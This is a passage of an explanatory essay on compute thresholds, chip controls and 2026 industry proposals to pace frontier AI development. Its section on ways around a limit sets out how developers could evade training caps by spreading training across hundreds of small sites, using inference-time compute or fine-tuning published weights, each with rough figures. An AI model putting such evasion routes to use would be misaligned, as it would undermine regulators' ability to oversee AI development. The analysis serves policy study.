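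But the controls seem to have limited the amount of computing power in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise that to roughly 8%. Moonshot expects that losing overseas computing power would at least double the time between its major models, which also suggests that chips are a real constraint.

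A new rule can't recall chips already in use, which can keep working for years. The chips smuggled into China have more than 20 times the computing power needed for a run of 10^26 calculations in 100 days, although they belong to many owners. The existing stock matters less if the industry keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold before a new rule would account for about 40% of total computing power after one year and 16% after two. But if an international halt also stopped chip production, the old chips would remain the whole stock, and inspectors would have to find them.

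### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The following table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train when a law comes into force. It assumes that chips don't improve.

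| Years after the law | Calculations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 58 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 7 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 57 | 0.1 megawatts |

After two years, a developer could train the same model with one-eighth of the permitted computation. To keep covering that model, the government would have to lower the threshold by about 65% a year. By the sixth year, the threshold would apply to any laboratory with 57 chips, and inspectors could no longer rely on power use to find such laboratories.

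Progress may now be faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of running a model with a given ability fell 13-fold each year, which implies that computation became about 8.5 times as efficient each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. If training improved as quickly, the model in the table would need 1.4 × 10^24 calculations after two years. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that some of the most important improvements benefit small and large training runs differently, so small developers may gain less than the table suggests.

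A fixed threshold can still identify the most advanced models, because their developers usually use more computation and use it more efficiently. It is much less useful for identifying every model with a particular dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of setting criteria for each model. Such rules would become outdated more slowly, but they would not cover a small group that could train a dangerous model with 57 chips.

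Governments could also try to slow the improvements themselves. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, lists 28 possible measures for verifying limits on AI research. They include rewards for whistleblowers, automated reviews of research code and permanent inspectors at AI companies. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978.

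Research would be much harder to monitor than large-scale training. According to Scher, developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need more chips to learn which are useful. Probably only tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to concentrate on the most likely violators. However, AI systems may soon do most of the work, and they can be copied and are easier to hide than people.

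### Other ways around a limit

A developer could spread its training over many small sites. This used to be impractical because chips working on the same model had to exchange results constantly. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters that take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them over a one-gigabit connection takes 27 minutes, which is too long to repeat after every training step. But if each site trains its own copy for five hours before the sites combine their results, the exchange adds only about 9% to the training time.

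With 300 sites, each would need fewer than 100 chips and about 190 kilowatts for the 10^26 run, so satellite images would be little help in finding them. A registry would still show who had bought the chips, and more sites would mean more people who might report the project. If each site had a 1% yearly chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed during the 100-day run would be about 56%. So spreading out training weakens site detection more than it weakens chip tracking. Scher suggests that an agreement might also have to ban research into these methods.

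A training limit doesn't restrict how much computation someone uses to run a model. A user can let it reason for longer, or run it many times and choose the best answer. Processing 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's simulated network attacks, would take K3 about 2 × 10^19 calculations, less than a millionth of its estimated training compute. A model that is harmless when it gives quick answers could therefore be dangerous when a user gives it more time. Developers can also train a model on the best of its own answers, and producing those answers looks much like serving customers, so inspectors would have to check what happens to the answers.

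Developers who start from published weights can skip most of the training. Training K3 on another trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 calculations, or 180 chips for 100 days. A law could count the original training towards the total, but K3's took an estimated 2.5 × 10^25 calculations, so the total would still be well below a threshold of 10^26. A limit on training works best if developers have not already published models near that limit.

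### Is limiting who can build AI a mistake?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because many people know how to build it and the cost of doing so keeps falling. Trying would require increasingly intrusive controls. It would also concentrate power in the few permitted companies, so a failure at one could affect everyone. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defences, which people need whether or not attackers use AI.

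The table above supports their argument about cost. A control that starts with 29,000 chips and ends with 57 would become either ineffective or very intrusive. Their argument is weaker against a temporary limit on the most advanced models, which still require enormous data centres. Such a limit could support resilience by giving defenders time to repair software before many attackers have the same tools.

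Sastry and colleagues also argue that rules on the use of AI are not enough by themselves. The authorities are unlikely to notice someone running a stolen or published model on a few chips, and one dangerous virus design could spread far beyond the person who requested it. They share the concern about intrusive controls and recommend exempting small-scale computing. That exemption protects ordinary users, but it also applies to the small models that worry Narayanan and Kapoor, so it doesn't solve the problem of falling costs.

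The danger of concentrating power is harder to answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Independent regulators and published criteria would reduce the risk of favouritism, but large companies would still find any licensing system easier to satisfy than new competitors would.

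### The proposals of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also set speed limits, partly to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models faster and faster. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, one of these limits would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

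Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if each of six generations of models had to wait, the total delay would be only 84 days. It could be less, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during the waits.

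OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had suggested measuring models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

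A perplexity limit would not become outdated as training became more efficient, because it applies to the model's performance rather than the computation used to train it. But the developer can learn a model's perplexity only by training it, so inspectors would have to monitor the training run and be able to stop it. Perplexity also misses abilities gained in post-training, which can make a model much better at a task without improving its general predictions of text.

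The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter version of Amodei's wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills in Congress on chips and the machines that make them.

| Proposal | What it would control | What enforcement would depend on |
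|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | use of a new model for AI research | evaluators inside the company |
| AI Futures Project's nine-month rule | use of recent models for AI research | evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's limits | how capable a model may become | a shared measure and access during training |
| Chip Security Act | where exported chips go | a way to verify a chip's location |
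| AI OVERWATCH Act | sales of advanced chips to China and other rivals | export licences and review by Congress |
| MATCH Act | sales of chipmaking equipment | cooperation from allied governments |

None of the three bills would limit training inside the United States, though location checks on chips could later help enforce an international limit. The companies propose American laws on research or model ability, but these would not bind a developer in China. Amodei answers that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That lead depends partly on China's shortage of chips, so chip smuggling reduces how long the United States can safely slow down.
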